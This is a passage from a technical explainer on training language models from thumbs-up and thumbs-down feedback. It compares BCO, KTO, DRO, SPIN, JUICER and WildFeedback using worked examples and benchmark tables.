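Before weighting, the odds of a thumbs-up are 10 to 1 for writing and 0.42 to 1 for code. Afterwards they are 2.3 to 1 for both, so the topic no longer helps predict the label. Using the classifier's raw odds of 10 and 0.42 as weights would have made the 300 thumbs-down count as 700.

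The correction wastes data because 60 complaints about writing carry 86% of the total weight. By a standard formula for unequal weights, the 300 thumbs-down are equivalent to about 81 equally weighted ones. One misclick on a poem counts as much as 24 complaints about code. If the model does write bad code, the weighting also reduces the influence of the complaints that could help most. A topic with no thumbs-up gets a weight of zero, so its complaints have no effect. A developer with enough labels could instead balance good and bad examples within each topic, which would keep more of the code complaints.

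### The tests of BCO

The evidence for BCO comes from two rather different versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, the win rate was 12.18% for plain cross-entropy and 16.16% for the loss with both the reward shift and the prompt weight. KTO failed on two of the three datasets with StableLM, an open model from Stability AI.

The June 2025 revision uses different models and tests, and its method no longer includes the prompt weight. Its abstract, which Jung and colleagues also published at the ACL conference that July, mentions the reward shift but not prompt matching. Only the 2024 version therefore provides evidence for the prompt weight. The remaining results in this part come from the revision.

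Jung and colleagues first trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets of preference pairs. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the test data. Plain cross-entropy beat supervised fine-tuning in every case but did worse than DPO. Adding the shift brought it roughly level with DPO, while KTO usually trailed. So KTO's failures on StableLM don't seem to be typical of the method.

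Models trained with BCO also wrote longer answers. On one dataset, the smaller Llama model wrote 417 tokens on average after BCO, 387 after DPO and about 323 after KTO or plain cross-entropy. Methods that produced longer answers generally had higher win rates. The researchers told GPT-4o to ignore length, but they didn't check whether it did.

The next test used HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses scored for helpfulness, with most prompts coming from real users. For DPO, the higher-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one. For BCO and KTO, only responses with the top score counted as a thumbs-up, about 39% of the 14,442. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two small ones.

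The threshold may partly explain this result. When both responses to a prompt are mediocre, DPO raises one relative to the other, while BCO marks both as bad.

Results on chat benchmarks are more mixed. The table shows win rates, in per cent, for two instruction-tuned models after training on HelpSteer2.

| | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard |
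|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 | 26.86 | 31.43 | 47.73 |
| DPO | 25.99 | 29.50 | 30.95 | 47.82 |
| IPO | 30.31 | 20.39 | 32.97 | 50.18 |
| KTO | 23.42 | 27.81 | 28.25 | 47.76 |
| BCO | 28.61 | 31.37 | 30.54 | 50.60 |

BCO has the highest Arena-Hard score on both models, but its leads over DPO on Llama and over IPO on Qwen could be chance, since the margin of error is about 2 points either way. On AlpacaEval 2, BCO scores clearly above DPO on Llama and slightly below DPO on Qwen, where only IPO improved on the starting model.

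KTO's weak results are harder to interpret. Jung and colleagues attribute them to its reference point, which can't go below zero. After supervised fine-tuning on the same data, the average implied reward of the training responses should become negative as the policy moves away from the reference model. BCO's shift can track this average below zero, but KTO's reference point settled at zero early in their training run and stayed there. The KTO policy ended up closer to the reference model than the DPO and BCO policies, which fits this explanation.

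It would also be consistent with a learning rate that was too low. All the methods trained on the preference pairs at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO on 8-billion-parameter models. In the HelpSteer2 win-rate test, the rate was 2 × 10⁻⁷. The appendix also lists a weight of 1.58 for KTO's bad examples in that test, although they already outnumbered the good ones. Unless this is a misprint, the total weight of the good examples was about 0.4 times that of the bad ones, while the recommended range for this ratio is 1 to 1.5.

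None of these tests used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a live product. Jung and colleagues name the lack of real benchmarks with binary labels as their main limitation.

### Direct Reward Optimisation: a value for every prompt

Richemond and colleagues start from the equation that caused the difficulty, r(x,y) = β s(x,y) + β log Z(x). They train a second network, V(x), to stand for β log Z(x), and penalise the squared error that remains:

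```
DRO loss = ½ × ( r(x,y) − V(x) − β s(x,y) )²
```

The reward can be any number. A program that passes 60% of its tests can have a reward of 0.6, and a four-star rating doesn't have to be converted to a thumbs-up. But the reward's scale matters, because with raw star ratings and β = 0.1, the loss would push the log-ratios of a five-star and a one-star answer 40 apart. Richemond and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

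The bracket in the loss also determines both updates:

```
policy update   ∝   ( r − V − β s ) × ∇ log π(y|x)
value update    ∝   ( r − V − β s ) × ∇ V(x)
```

The earlier example of a hard and an easy prompt, with β = 1, shows what the value network adds. Each column gives the loss's target log-ratio.

| | Hard, good | Hard, bad | Easy, good | Easy, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
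| V(x), one value per prompt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Target log-ratio | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.14 | −0.86 |
| Target if V is 0.58 for both prompts | 0.42 | −0.58 | 0.42 | −0.58 |

The targets match the best policy when each prompt has its own value. If both prompts share one value, no policy can reach the targets, because the probabilities on the hard prompt would add up to only 75%.

DRO also stops raising a response's log-ratio once it reaches the target. If the good response to the easy prompt already has a log-ratio of 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 0.86 − 0.5 = −0.36, and the update makes the response less likely even though a user liked it. BCO would keep raising it, because approval looks certain when the log has one thumbs-up and no complaints. IPO and DPO differ in a similar way.

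Richemond and colleagues prove that the best policy and its value function are the only pair that minimizes the loss, and that developers can train the two separately. The proof assumes that the model that generated the logged responses and the reference model can produce exactly the same set of responses, and it treats the loss as an average over all those responses.

A real log may hold only one response per prompt. The loss can then also reach zero if the value network memorises the reward of every logged response, so that V(x) equals r(x,y), and the policy doesn't change, so that every log-ratio is zero. A network usually gives similar values to similar prompts, so it can't easily fit every label. DRO therefore depends on the value network learning which kinds of prompt tend to get high rewards, without memorising individual ratings.

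Without the value network, the method again needs several responses per prompt. For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − β s over the logged responses to that prompt, so the loss becomes the variance of r − β s, which is zero when there is only one response. With two responses, the loss compares the difference in reward with the difference in implied reward. If a preference label replaces the difference in reward, the loss reduces to the IPO loss. Richemond and colleagues also tried computing the variance across different prompts in a batch, which beat supervised fine-tuning but did worse than the version with a value network.

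Errors in V carry over to the policy. The paper's bound on the damage is:

```
| log( π_V(y|x) / π_opt(y|x) ) |   ≤   (2/β) × max over y of  | error in V(x) × ( 1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |
```

Here μ is the model that generated the log, and π_V is the policy trained with the imperfect V. The bound is zero if π_V gives every response the same probability as μ, and it grows as the two diverge. Suppose β is 0.1, V is off by 0.1, and the largest increase in any response's probability from μ to π_V is a factor of 2. The bound is then 2, so a probability could be wrong by a factor of about 7.

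### DRO against KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared the two methods on UltraFeedback using T5, an older family of Google language models. Another Google model, PaLM 2, judged the answers.

| | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against supervised fine-tuning | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

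DRO clearly outperformed KTO at both model sizes, though by less on the larger model. DRO had more information in this comparison because it used the numerical scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above its batch average. With real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, both methods would have only the binary label. The researchers tried three regularisation strengths for KTO, and the strongest worked best, so an even stronger setting might have narrowed the gap.

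A further experiment with shorter training casts doubt on how much the separate values contributed. On the smaller model, DRO beat supervised fine-tuning 76.6% of the time with a value for each prompt and 72.1% of the time with one value for the whole batch. This 4.5-point difference is smaller than DRO's lead over KTO. Sharing one network between the policy and the values lowered the win rate much more, to 55.5%. A developer who uses DRO therefore has to train and store a second network, which KTO and BCO don't need.

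UltraFeedback can contain several responses to the same prompt, which makes it harder for the value network to memorise individual rewards. The experiment therefore doesn't show how DRO behaves on a log with one response per prompt. Richemond and colleagues describe their study as limited in number of tasks and model size.

### Training on approvals only

Some products record only one kind of feedback, such as a "like" button with no "dislike" button. BCO can't calculate its shift without both labels. DRO learns nothing if every reward is 1, because setting V(x) to 1 and leaving the policy unchanged gives a perfect fit.

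Approvals alone still support a simple method, supervised fine-tuning on the approved responses. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive it from the goal of making a good outcome as likely as possible. By Bayes' rule, the approved responses to a prompt follow this distribution:

```
P(y | approved, x)  =  π_ref(y|x) × P(approved | x,y) / P(approved | x)
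```

Keeping only the approved responses gives samples from this distribution, and fine-tuning fits the policy to them. One round shifts the policy towards what users like but doesn't make it choose the better style every time. Suppose a model answers half the time in a plain style that 90% of users approve of, and half the time in an ornate style that 60% approve of. After fine-tuning, it would use the plain style 60% of the time.

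The method is stable because the update for a word shrinks as its probability approaches one. But it pulls the policy towards whichever model wrote the responses. If last year's model wrote them, fine-tuning today's model on them could make it worse, even though users approved of every one.

Approvals from one person can also serve as the positive half of a dataset. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* treats a user's own data as positive and other users' data as a source of implied negatives. Much of what other people like would please this user too, so marking all of it as bad would penalise ordinary competence. The method corrects for the overlap with positive-unlabelled learning, the approach described earlier for thumbs-up among unmarked responses. If a share p of the other users' data would also suit this user, and resembles the user's own data, the usual correction in that field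 is:

```
(1 − p) × average loss on unwanted responses
      =  average loss on other users' responses  −  p × average loss on this user's responses
```

Both losses on the right treat the responses as bad. The developer can compute each average without knowing which responses are unwanted, but has to estimate p.

### Training on rejections only

In the opposite case, the log contains complaints but no praise. The obvious method, reversing fine-tuning to lower the probability of every rejected response, usually ruins the model.

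Whether training raises or lowers the probability p of a word, the size of the gradient on the word's score is proportional to 1 − p. Updates that raise p therefore shrink to zero as p approaches one, while updates that lower p grow toward their maximum size as p approaches zero. The log-probability can fall without limit, so the loss that lowers it has no minimum.

Unlike an approval, a rejection also doesn't identify a response that should become more likely, so the probability taken from the rejected response can go to any alternative, including nonsense.

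Abdolmaleki and colleagues obtain a stable method from the same goal that gave fine-tuning on approvals. They replace the probability that a response is good with one minus the probability that it is bad. The objective then splits into two parts:

```
maximise:   − average log π(y|x) over rejected responses   −   κ × KL(π_ref, π)
```

The weight κ (β in the paper) sets the strength of the second part, a KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order from the one used so far. It therefore averages over the reference model's responses and becomes very large if the policy stops giving them. Together, the two parts train the policy to avoid what users rejected and otherwise behave like the reference model.

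In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model gives 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Users reject A. Ideally, B and C would split A's probability in proportion to their own, rising to 60% and 40%. The table shows the eventual result of repeatedly updating the three responses' scores.

| κ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
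| 1.5 | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 45% | 30% |

Without a KL term, the policy drops A as intended, but it also drops C, which received no complaints. Lowering A's probability raises B's faster than C's because B was already more likely, and the gap keeps growing. At κ = 2 the result is exactly right, and at higher values the policy still gives some probability to A, the rejected response.

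The ideal κ is one divided by the share of the reference model's responses that are bad. That share is 50% here, but it varies by prompt. In the earlier example, the ideal κ would be 1.25 for the hard prompt, where 80% of responses were bad, and 5 for the easy prompt, where 20% were. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tune a single κ for all prompts. A team that only has complaints can't calculate the ideal value because it doesn't know how many of the other responses were bad.

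Their experiments with simulated robots fit this account. Learning from rejections alone required κ above 1, and training without the KL term could quickly collapse. Learning from approvals alone worked at every κ they tried, including zero.

The most striking result comes from a robot stacking objects, with a single good or bad label for each situation. The researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts and labelled the steps of the first 40,000. "Imitation" in the table means copying all 140,000 attempts, good and bad, which also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

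| Training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 24 |
| Approvals | 27 |
| Approvals and imitation | 26 |
| Rejections and imitation | 77 |
| Approvals, rejections and imitation | 93 |

Learning from approvals improved almost nothing over imitation alone, while learning from rejections more than tripled the reward. The recordings already contained enough good behaviour, and the robot mainly had to learn which parts not to copy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong. By contrast, Jindal and colleagues' language models depended more on the good examples.

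The robot experiment also suggests a use for unlabelled responses, since its 100,000 unlabelled attempts helped to estimate the KL term. In the invented week, at least 75,000 responses have no feedback, and they could serve the same purpose if the reference model generated them. They would help keep the policy close to the reference model, and nobody would have to assume that they were good or bad. For language models, developers can estimate the term more accurately by comparing the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to every possible next token at each position in a response.

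Abdolmaleki and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B on about 500,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote four new responses, and a reward model labelled the best two good and the other two bad. The policy improved when trained on only the good responses, and on only the bad ones if κ was high enough. With both, it improved fastest and was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Its reward reached a good level early, but partway through training GPT-4 began to prefer its answers less often. Because the labels came from a reward model judging fresh responses, the experiment doesn't show whether a language model can learn safely from a log of old complaints.

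## Making pairs from single labels: synthetic rejected examples and real feedback

In the invented week, 700 responses have a thumbs-up but lack a worse response to the same prompt, and 300 have a thumbs-down but lack a better one. To train on them with DPO, a team has to supply the missing responses. Both responses in each new pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) still cancels. But the user judged only one of them, so the comparison is the developer's guess. The DPO loss treats that guess the same as a choice that a user made.

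### A worse answer for a liked response

The simplest way to get a rejected answer is to use a weaker model. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long they have to return a jacket, and likes the answer. The developer sends the same question to a smaller model and records its answer as rejected, assuming that smaller models usually do worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen 2.5. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, so by GPT-4o's standards about one pair in five was mislabeled. A thumbs-up on the chosen answer should reduce that share, but it doesn't help with easy questions, which both models answer correctly.

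Developers can also add an error to the liked answer on purpose, for instance by changing "30 days" to "14 days", and use the result as the rejected answer. They then know exactly what is wrong with it, and its length and style stay the same. This method helped DPO in *SeaPO*, but it works only if the policy might make the mistake. The policy would never write "900 years", so making that answer rarer changes almost nothing. At the start of training, DPO still gives such an absurd error the same gradient weight as a plausible one.

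A third source of rejected responses is the policy itself. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), Chen, Deng and colleagues introduce SPIN, which starts with a fine-tuned model and the example answers it was trained on. The model writes a new response to each prompt, and this response is paired as the rejected half with the example answer as the chosen half. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit, notes that the loss is identical to DPO's. After each round, the trained policy becomes the new reference model and writes the next set of rejected responses.

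One of their prompts is about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The stored answer suggests buses but includes a disclaimer about having no current data. According to the model's own answer, 55% of commuters drive and 23% use public transport, but the model may well have made up these figures.

Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters on 50,000 stored conversations. Its average score on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, about the score that DPO reached with 62,000 additional preference pairs. More supervised fine-tuning on the stored answers did not raise the score further and sometimes lowered it.

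At the start of a round, however, SPIN's average update points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning. Every pair has a weight of 0.5, and the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses is zero, because its probabilities must always add up to one:

```
average update  ∝  average ∇ log π(stored answer|x)  −  average ∇ log π(own response|x)
                =  average ∇ log π(stored answer|x)  −  0
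```

The rejected responses begin to matter, on average, only after the policy has moved away from the model that wrote them.

Liked responses from a feedback log can replace the stored answers if they are better than what the policy would write now. On the earlier hard prompt, where 20% of the model's responses were good, a new sample is bad four times out of five and makes a useful rejected response. On the easy prompt, where 80% were good, four pairs in five contain two good responses, and DPO makes one of them less likely for no reason. Such pairs become more common as the policy improves.

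Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the policy's responses follow the same distribution as the stored answers. The log therefore limits how good the policy can get. Like fine-tuning on approved responses, SPIN can pull a newer policy back towards an older model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much this could hurt performance. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's responses from a selection of WildChat conversations, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Users had complained in more than half of those conversations, so a log of liked responses should do less damage.

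### Which differences DPO learns

The customer liked a short, correct answer in plain prose that said 30 days. A weaker model's answer said 14 days and was long and full of bullet points. The two answers differ in correctness, length and format, and the pair doesn't show which of these the customer cared about.

To see what DPO does with such pairs, suppose the log-ratio of a response is a sum of three weights:

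```
s(x,y)  =  w_correct × correct  +  w_short × short  +  w_plain × plain
```

Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not, and all the weights start at zero. The pair's margin is β times the sum of the three weights, so every update raises them equally. With β = 0.1, each weight is 10 when the margin reaches 3.

The developer wants the policy to prefer a correct answer even if it is long and bulleted. The table shows, for each set of training pairs, how strongly the policy would prefer such an answer to a short, plain, wrong one.

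| Training pairs | Weights: correct, short, plain | Predicted preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer is wrong, long and bulleted | 10, 10, 10 | 27% |
| The same pairs, if length and layout are easier to learn | 4, 13, 13 | 10% |
| Rejected answer is wrong but has the same length and layout | 30, 0, 0 | 95% |
| Rejected answer is always wrong, but the chosen one is long and bulleted in half the pairs | 30, 0, 0 | 95% |

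The margin on the training pairs is 3 in every row, so the training loss can't reveal the problem. The second row may be the most realistic for a language model, since length and layout affect many tokens, while correctness here depends on one number. A developer can avoid the problem by making the rejected example a damaged copy of the liked answer with the same form, or by balancing length and layout across the dataset.

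Geng and colleagues tested this kind of learning with an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with two or three headings, fewer than it normally wrote.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
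| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both | 6.1 |

After DPO training on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs showed that more headings were better but not how many were enough, and DPO's implicit KL penalty didn't keep the number reasonable. Similarly, if synthetic rejected answers are consistently a little longer than the chosen ones, the model could learn to write answers that are far too short.

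### Pairs of two weak responses

Going beyond the training examples is useful when they differ in quality. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that a pair can improve a model that already writes better responses than either one in the pair, provided that the chosen response is better than the rejected one in ways that matter.

They first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model close to or above the level of the small Llama model, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

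A larger experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The Tülu 3 team had collected responses from strong models to 271,000 prompts and spent about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues generated responses to the same prompts with two small models and always labelled the response from the larger of the two as chosen.

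| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. Even using answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the chosen responses helped, although that model averages only 45.8 on these benchmarks.

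A simplified mathematical model explains how this is possible. Geng and colleagues represent a student and two teachers as directions in a space with many dimensions, and measure each one's quality by its cosine with the ideal direction. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the two teachers. Suppose their cosines are 0.3 and 0.1. Both are poor, but their difference still has a component of 0.2 towards the ideal. The student improves if:

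```
(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²)   >   α_student × overlap
```

Each α is a cosine. The overlap measures how closely the part of the teachers' difference outside the ideal direction aligns with the student's own errors. The overlap can be up to 0.21 for a student with a cosine of 0.6, but only 0.02 for one with a cosine of 0.95. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. Training also has to stop before the student learns the teachers' errors.

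This argument holds for errors that are unrelated to the student's, but not for a systematic difference, such as length, that is in the same direction in every pair.

Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. The trained models performed better as the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought little further improvement. Once the chosen responses were as good as those of the model being trained, improving them further made little difference.

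Two pairings made the model worse. Both used the largest Qwen model's answers as the chosen half and another strong model's answers as the rejected half. The probabilities of both halves fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers much better than its own. A strong model is therefore a risky source of rejected answers, even when the chosen answers are better.

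### A better answer for a disliked response

After a thumbs-down, the developer could ask a stronger model to answer the prompt again. The new answer is a valid chosen half of the pair if it avoids whatever bothered the user, which the developer can often learn from a written complaint but not from a click alone.

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, used complaints to correct the replies of BlenderBot 2, a chatbot made by Meta. In their data, crowdworkers had rated every reply and explained what was wrong with the bad ones. The researchers kept the ratings for only 20% of the replies, to imitate a product whose users seldom click. (Users of the later BlenderBot 3 rated 5% to 6% of its messages.) Their method, JUICER, has four steps:

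1. Train a classifier to recognise good and bad replies, and a second model, the corrector, to turn a bad reply into a good one with the help of the complaint.
2. Use the classifier to label the other 80% of the replies.
3. For each bad reply, have the corrector write 60 new versions and keep the one that the classifier rates highest. If it rates them all as bad, skip the example.
4. Retrain the chatbot on the good replies and the corrections.

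Some complaints don't help the corrector. "You are talking nonsense!" shows that a reply was bad but not how to improve it, while a user who objects to a change of topic and asks to go back to fruit has described what a better reply would do. JUICER filters complaints by how similar they are in meaning to the chatbot's next reply in the log, assuming that a similar reply means the chatbot understood the complaint. About 62% of the cases passed this filter. At that rate, the 3,000 complaints in the invented week would supply 1,860 pairs, almost four times the number of side-by-side choices.

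Crowdworkers then talked to the retrained chatbots and judged each reply.

| Training | Good replies | Overall rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 2 | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Human-written corrections only | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 |

DIRECTOR is a training method that also teaches the model to avoid bad replies. The overall rating improved only with DIRECTOR, so the bad replies were worth keeping. None of these chatbots used DPO, but a bad reply and its correction are the kind of pair that DPO needs.

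The weak point is the classifier that picks the correction. Its accuracy was about 95%, averaged over good and bad replies, when it could read the user's next message. A new correction has no next message, and a version trained without one was about 75% accurate. On real BlenderBot 3 conversations, accuracy was only 60% even with the next message, compared with 50% for guessing. Shi, Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that real users won't explain every bad reply the way their crowdworkers did.

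*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to real conversations from WildChat. GPT-4 searched almost 149,000 multi-turn conversations for messages expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found some in 12.8% of them. For each complaint, it summarised what the user wanted, such as concise and direct answers. The response that drew the complaint became the rejected half of a pair, and GPT-4 wrote the chosen half using the summary and an instruction to keep the response safe. This produced 20,281 pairs.

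The training prompt stops before the user's complaint, so the policy has to learn to satisfy the wish expressed in the complaint without reading it. That makes sense if most people who send this prompt want the same thing, but it fails if the wish was personal or new. For example, if a user asks for a poem and then asks for autumn in it, training on that exchange would teach the policy to put autumn into poems for everyone.

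In a second version of the dataset, the policy being trained wrote both responses, the chosen one with the summary and the rejected one without it. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the responses in 500 pairs from each version, using the summary as a checklist. GPT-4's own chosen responses won over 70% of the time, but the smaller models' chosen responses won only about half the time. The researchers therefore discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs per model.

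Without the checklist, GPT-4 often preferred the response that ignored the user's wishes. An AI judge that isn't shown the complaint can therefore swap the chosen and rejected responses.

### The user's own edit

If a customer service agent changes "within 14 days" to "within 30 days" in the shop assistant's answer before sending it, the log already contains a preference pair, with the original answer as the rejected example and the edited one as the preferred example. The developer only has to assume that the agent made the change because the original was worse.

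DPO concentrates on the change automatically. A language model computes the probability of a response one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the text before it. Everything before the first change is the same in both versions and cancels:

```
log π(edited|x) − log π(original|x)  =  the same difference, counted from the first changed token onwards
```

The policy therefore can't learn anything accidental about length or layout from the agent's edit. But the two versions are very similar, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in such pairs.

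Edits can also add facts that the model couldn't have known. If the agent replaces "Dear customer" with "Dear Ms Okafor", and the name isn't in the prompt, DPO trains the policy to invent names. Developers should remove such edits. The remaining pairs will still cover mostly mild failures, because people edit responses that are worth saving and discard the rest. The programmers in SWE-chat often deleted their agents' code, which left no better version to pair with it.

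The human-written corrections in the BlenderBot experiment raised the share of good replies by about 6 percentage points, but they are only loosely comparable evidence because crowdworkers wrote them as part of a task, not for their own use.

### Training on WildFeedback

Shi, Wang and colleagues trained three open models on each version of their dataset, first with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then with DPO. For comparison, they made two similar datasets from UltraFeedback prompts, without user feedback. In one, GPT-4 wrote two responses and picked the better one. In the other, the policy wrote five responses, GPT-4 picked the best, and the rejected response was drawn at random from the other four. The table gives win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

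| Training data | Phi 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Phi 3, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 2, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 15.4 | 22.9 | 20.6 | 28.7 | 24.9 |
| WildFeedback, policy's responses | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 22.1 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| UltraFeedback, policy's responses | 27.2 | 28.7 | 28.8 | 20.2 | 38.3 | 29.2 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 version | 34.9 | 32.4 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 39.4 | 27.9 |
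| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 version | 32.5 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 40.6 | 27.6 |

WildFeedback did better than the corresponding UltraFeedback data in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though often by less than 2 points. Without the length correction, UltraFeedback led in three of the six AlpacaEval comparisons.

The advantage was clearer on 540 held-out prompts from WildChat. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama 3 model trained on the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback beat its UltraFeedback counterpart 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. When the judge had a checklist of what the users wanted, the WildFeedback model won 50.8% of the time. GPT-4 had also written the summaries and the chosen responses, so the test favours models that match GPT-4's description of what users want. GPT-4 agreed with human judges 57% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 63% of the time.

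The prompts in the two datasets differ as well as the feedback. Real prompts from WildChat may have helped even if nobody had complained.

### New samples ranked by a reward model or an AI judge

A developer can also keep only the prompt from the log. The policy generates several new responses, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a pair. This needs no thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the scores have to rank responses as users would. Choosing the extremes makes scoring errors matter more, because the top response is often one the scorer overrates.

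The main argument for new samples is that they are on-policy. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on toy problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale chat data. Methods that sampled from the current policy or actively lowered the probability of bad responses generally did better than imitating stored good responses. Each technique helped most when the reference model rarely gave the best responses, and using both helped more than using either alone. Imitation could be enough when the reference model already gave good responses often.

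The reward model in their setup learned from the same stored preferences as the other methods, so new human judgements can't explain the advantage. It may come from sampling new responses as the model improves. If the reference model gives the best kind of response once in 1,000 attempts, four stored samples include it for only 0.4% of prompts. Once training has raised that probability to 1 in 20, four new samples include it 19% of the time, and training can reinforce it directly.

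Peng and colleagues tested this with WildReward, their reward model trained on users' replies in WildChat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 prompts. In the offline runs, the model wrote four responses to each prompt before training. In the online runs, the current policy wrote eight per prompt during training. Both kinds of run paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

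| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 55.7 | 49.6 | 58.1 |
| Offline, WildReward | 33.8 | 55.4 | 48.6 | 58.6 |
| Online, ArmoRM | 37.9 | 57.7 | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| Online, WildReward | 41.3 | 63.5 | 51.6 | 62.6 |

WildReward did better than ArmoRM, a conventional reward model trained on preference pairs, in the same online setting. This is encouraging for anyone who has user complaints but no preference pairs. The offline run brought almost no improvement. Peng and colleagues suggest that as the policy changed, its responses stopped resembling the stored ones.

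The number of samples may explain part of the gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of four responses are about 2.1 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of eight are about 2.8 apart. The responses in each online pair therefore probably differed more in score, in addition to being fresher.

The poor offline result also seems to conflict with the Tülu experiment, in which stored pairs from other models added 6 points. A likely explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through extensive preference training, while the Tülu starting model had none. When Geng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on stored pairs, its average rose by only 0.6 points with the filtered UltraFeedback data and by 0.4 points with pairs that ranked its own answers above a smaller model's. These gains are close to Peng and colleagues' 0.5, although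 the benchmarks differ. Most deployed chat models have also had preference training, so stored pairs may help them less than the Tülu result suggests.

### Synthetic and user-rejected responses compared

None of these experiments replaces a response that a user rejected with a synthetic one while keeping the prompt and the chosen response fixed. The two versions of WildFeedback come closest. One uses the response that drew the complaint as the rejected example, and the other uses a new response from the policy. The version with the real rejected responses gave better results for Phi 3 and Llama 3 but worse results for Qwen 2. However, GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses in one version and the policy wrote them in the other, so we can't tell from the table what the rejected responses contributed.

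There is also no direct comparison between DPO on constructed pairs and a method such as KTO or BCO on the original thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a related result from Shi, Dinan and colleagues, JUICER with DIRECTOR did better than DIRECTOR alone, even when DIRECTOR alone had good-or-bad labels for every reply and JUICER had them for only 20%. This suggests that a correction based on a complaint adds something that more labels don't. The result is little evidence about pairs made from a bare thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because those ratings come with no complaint to guide a correction.

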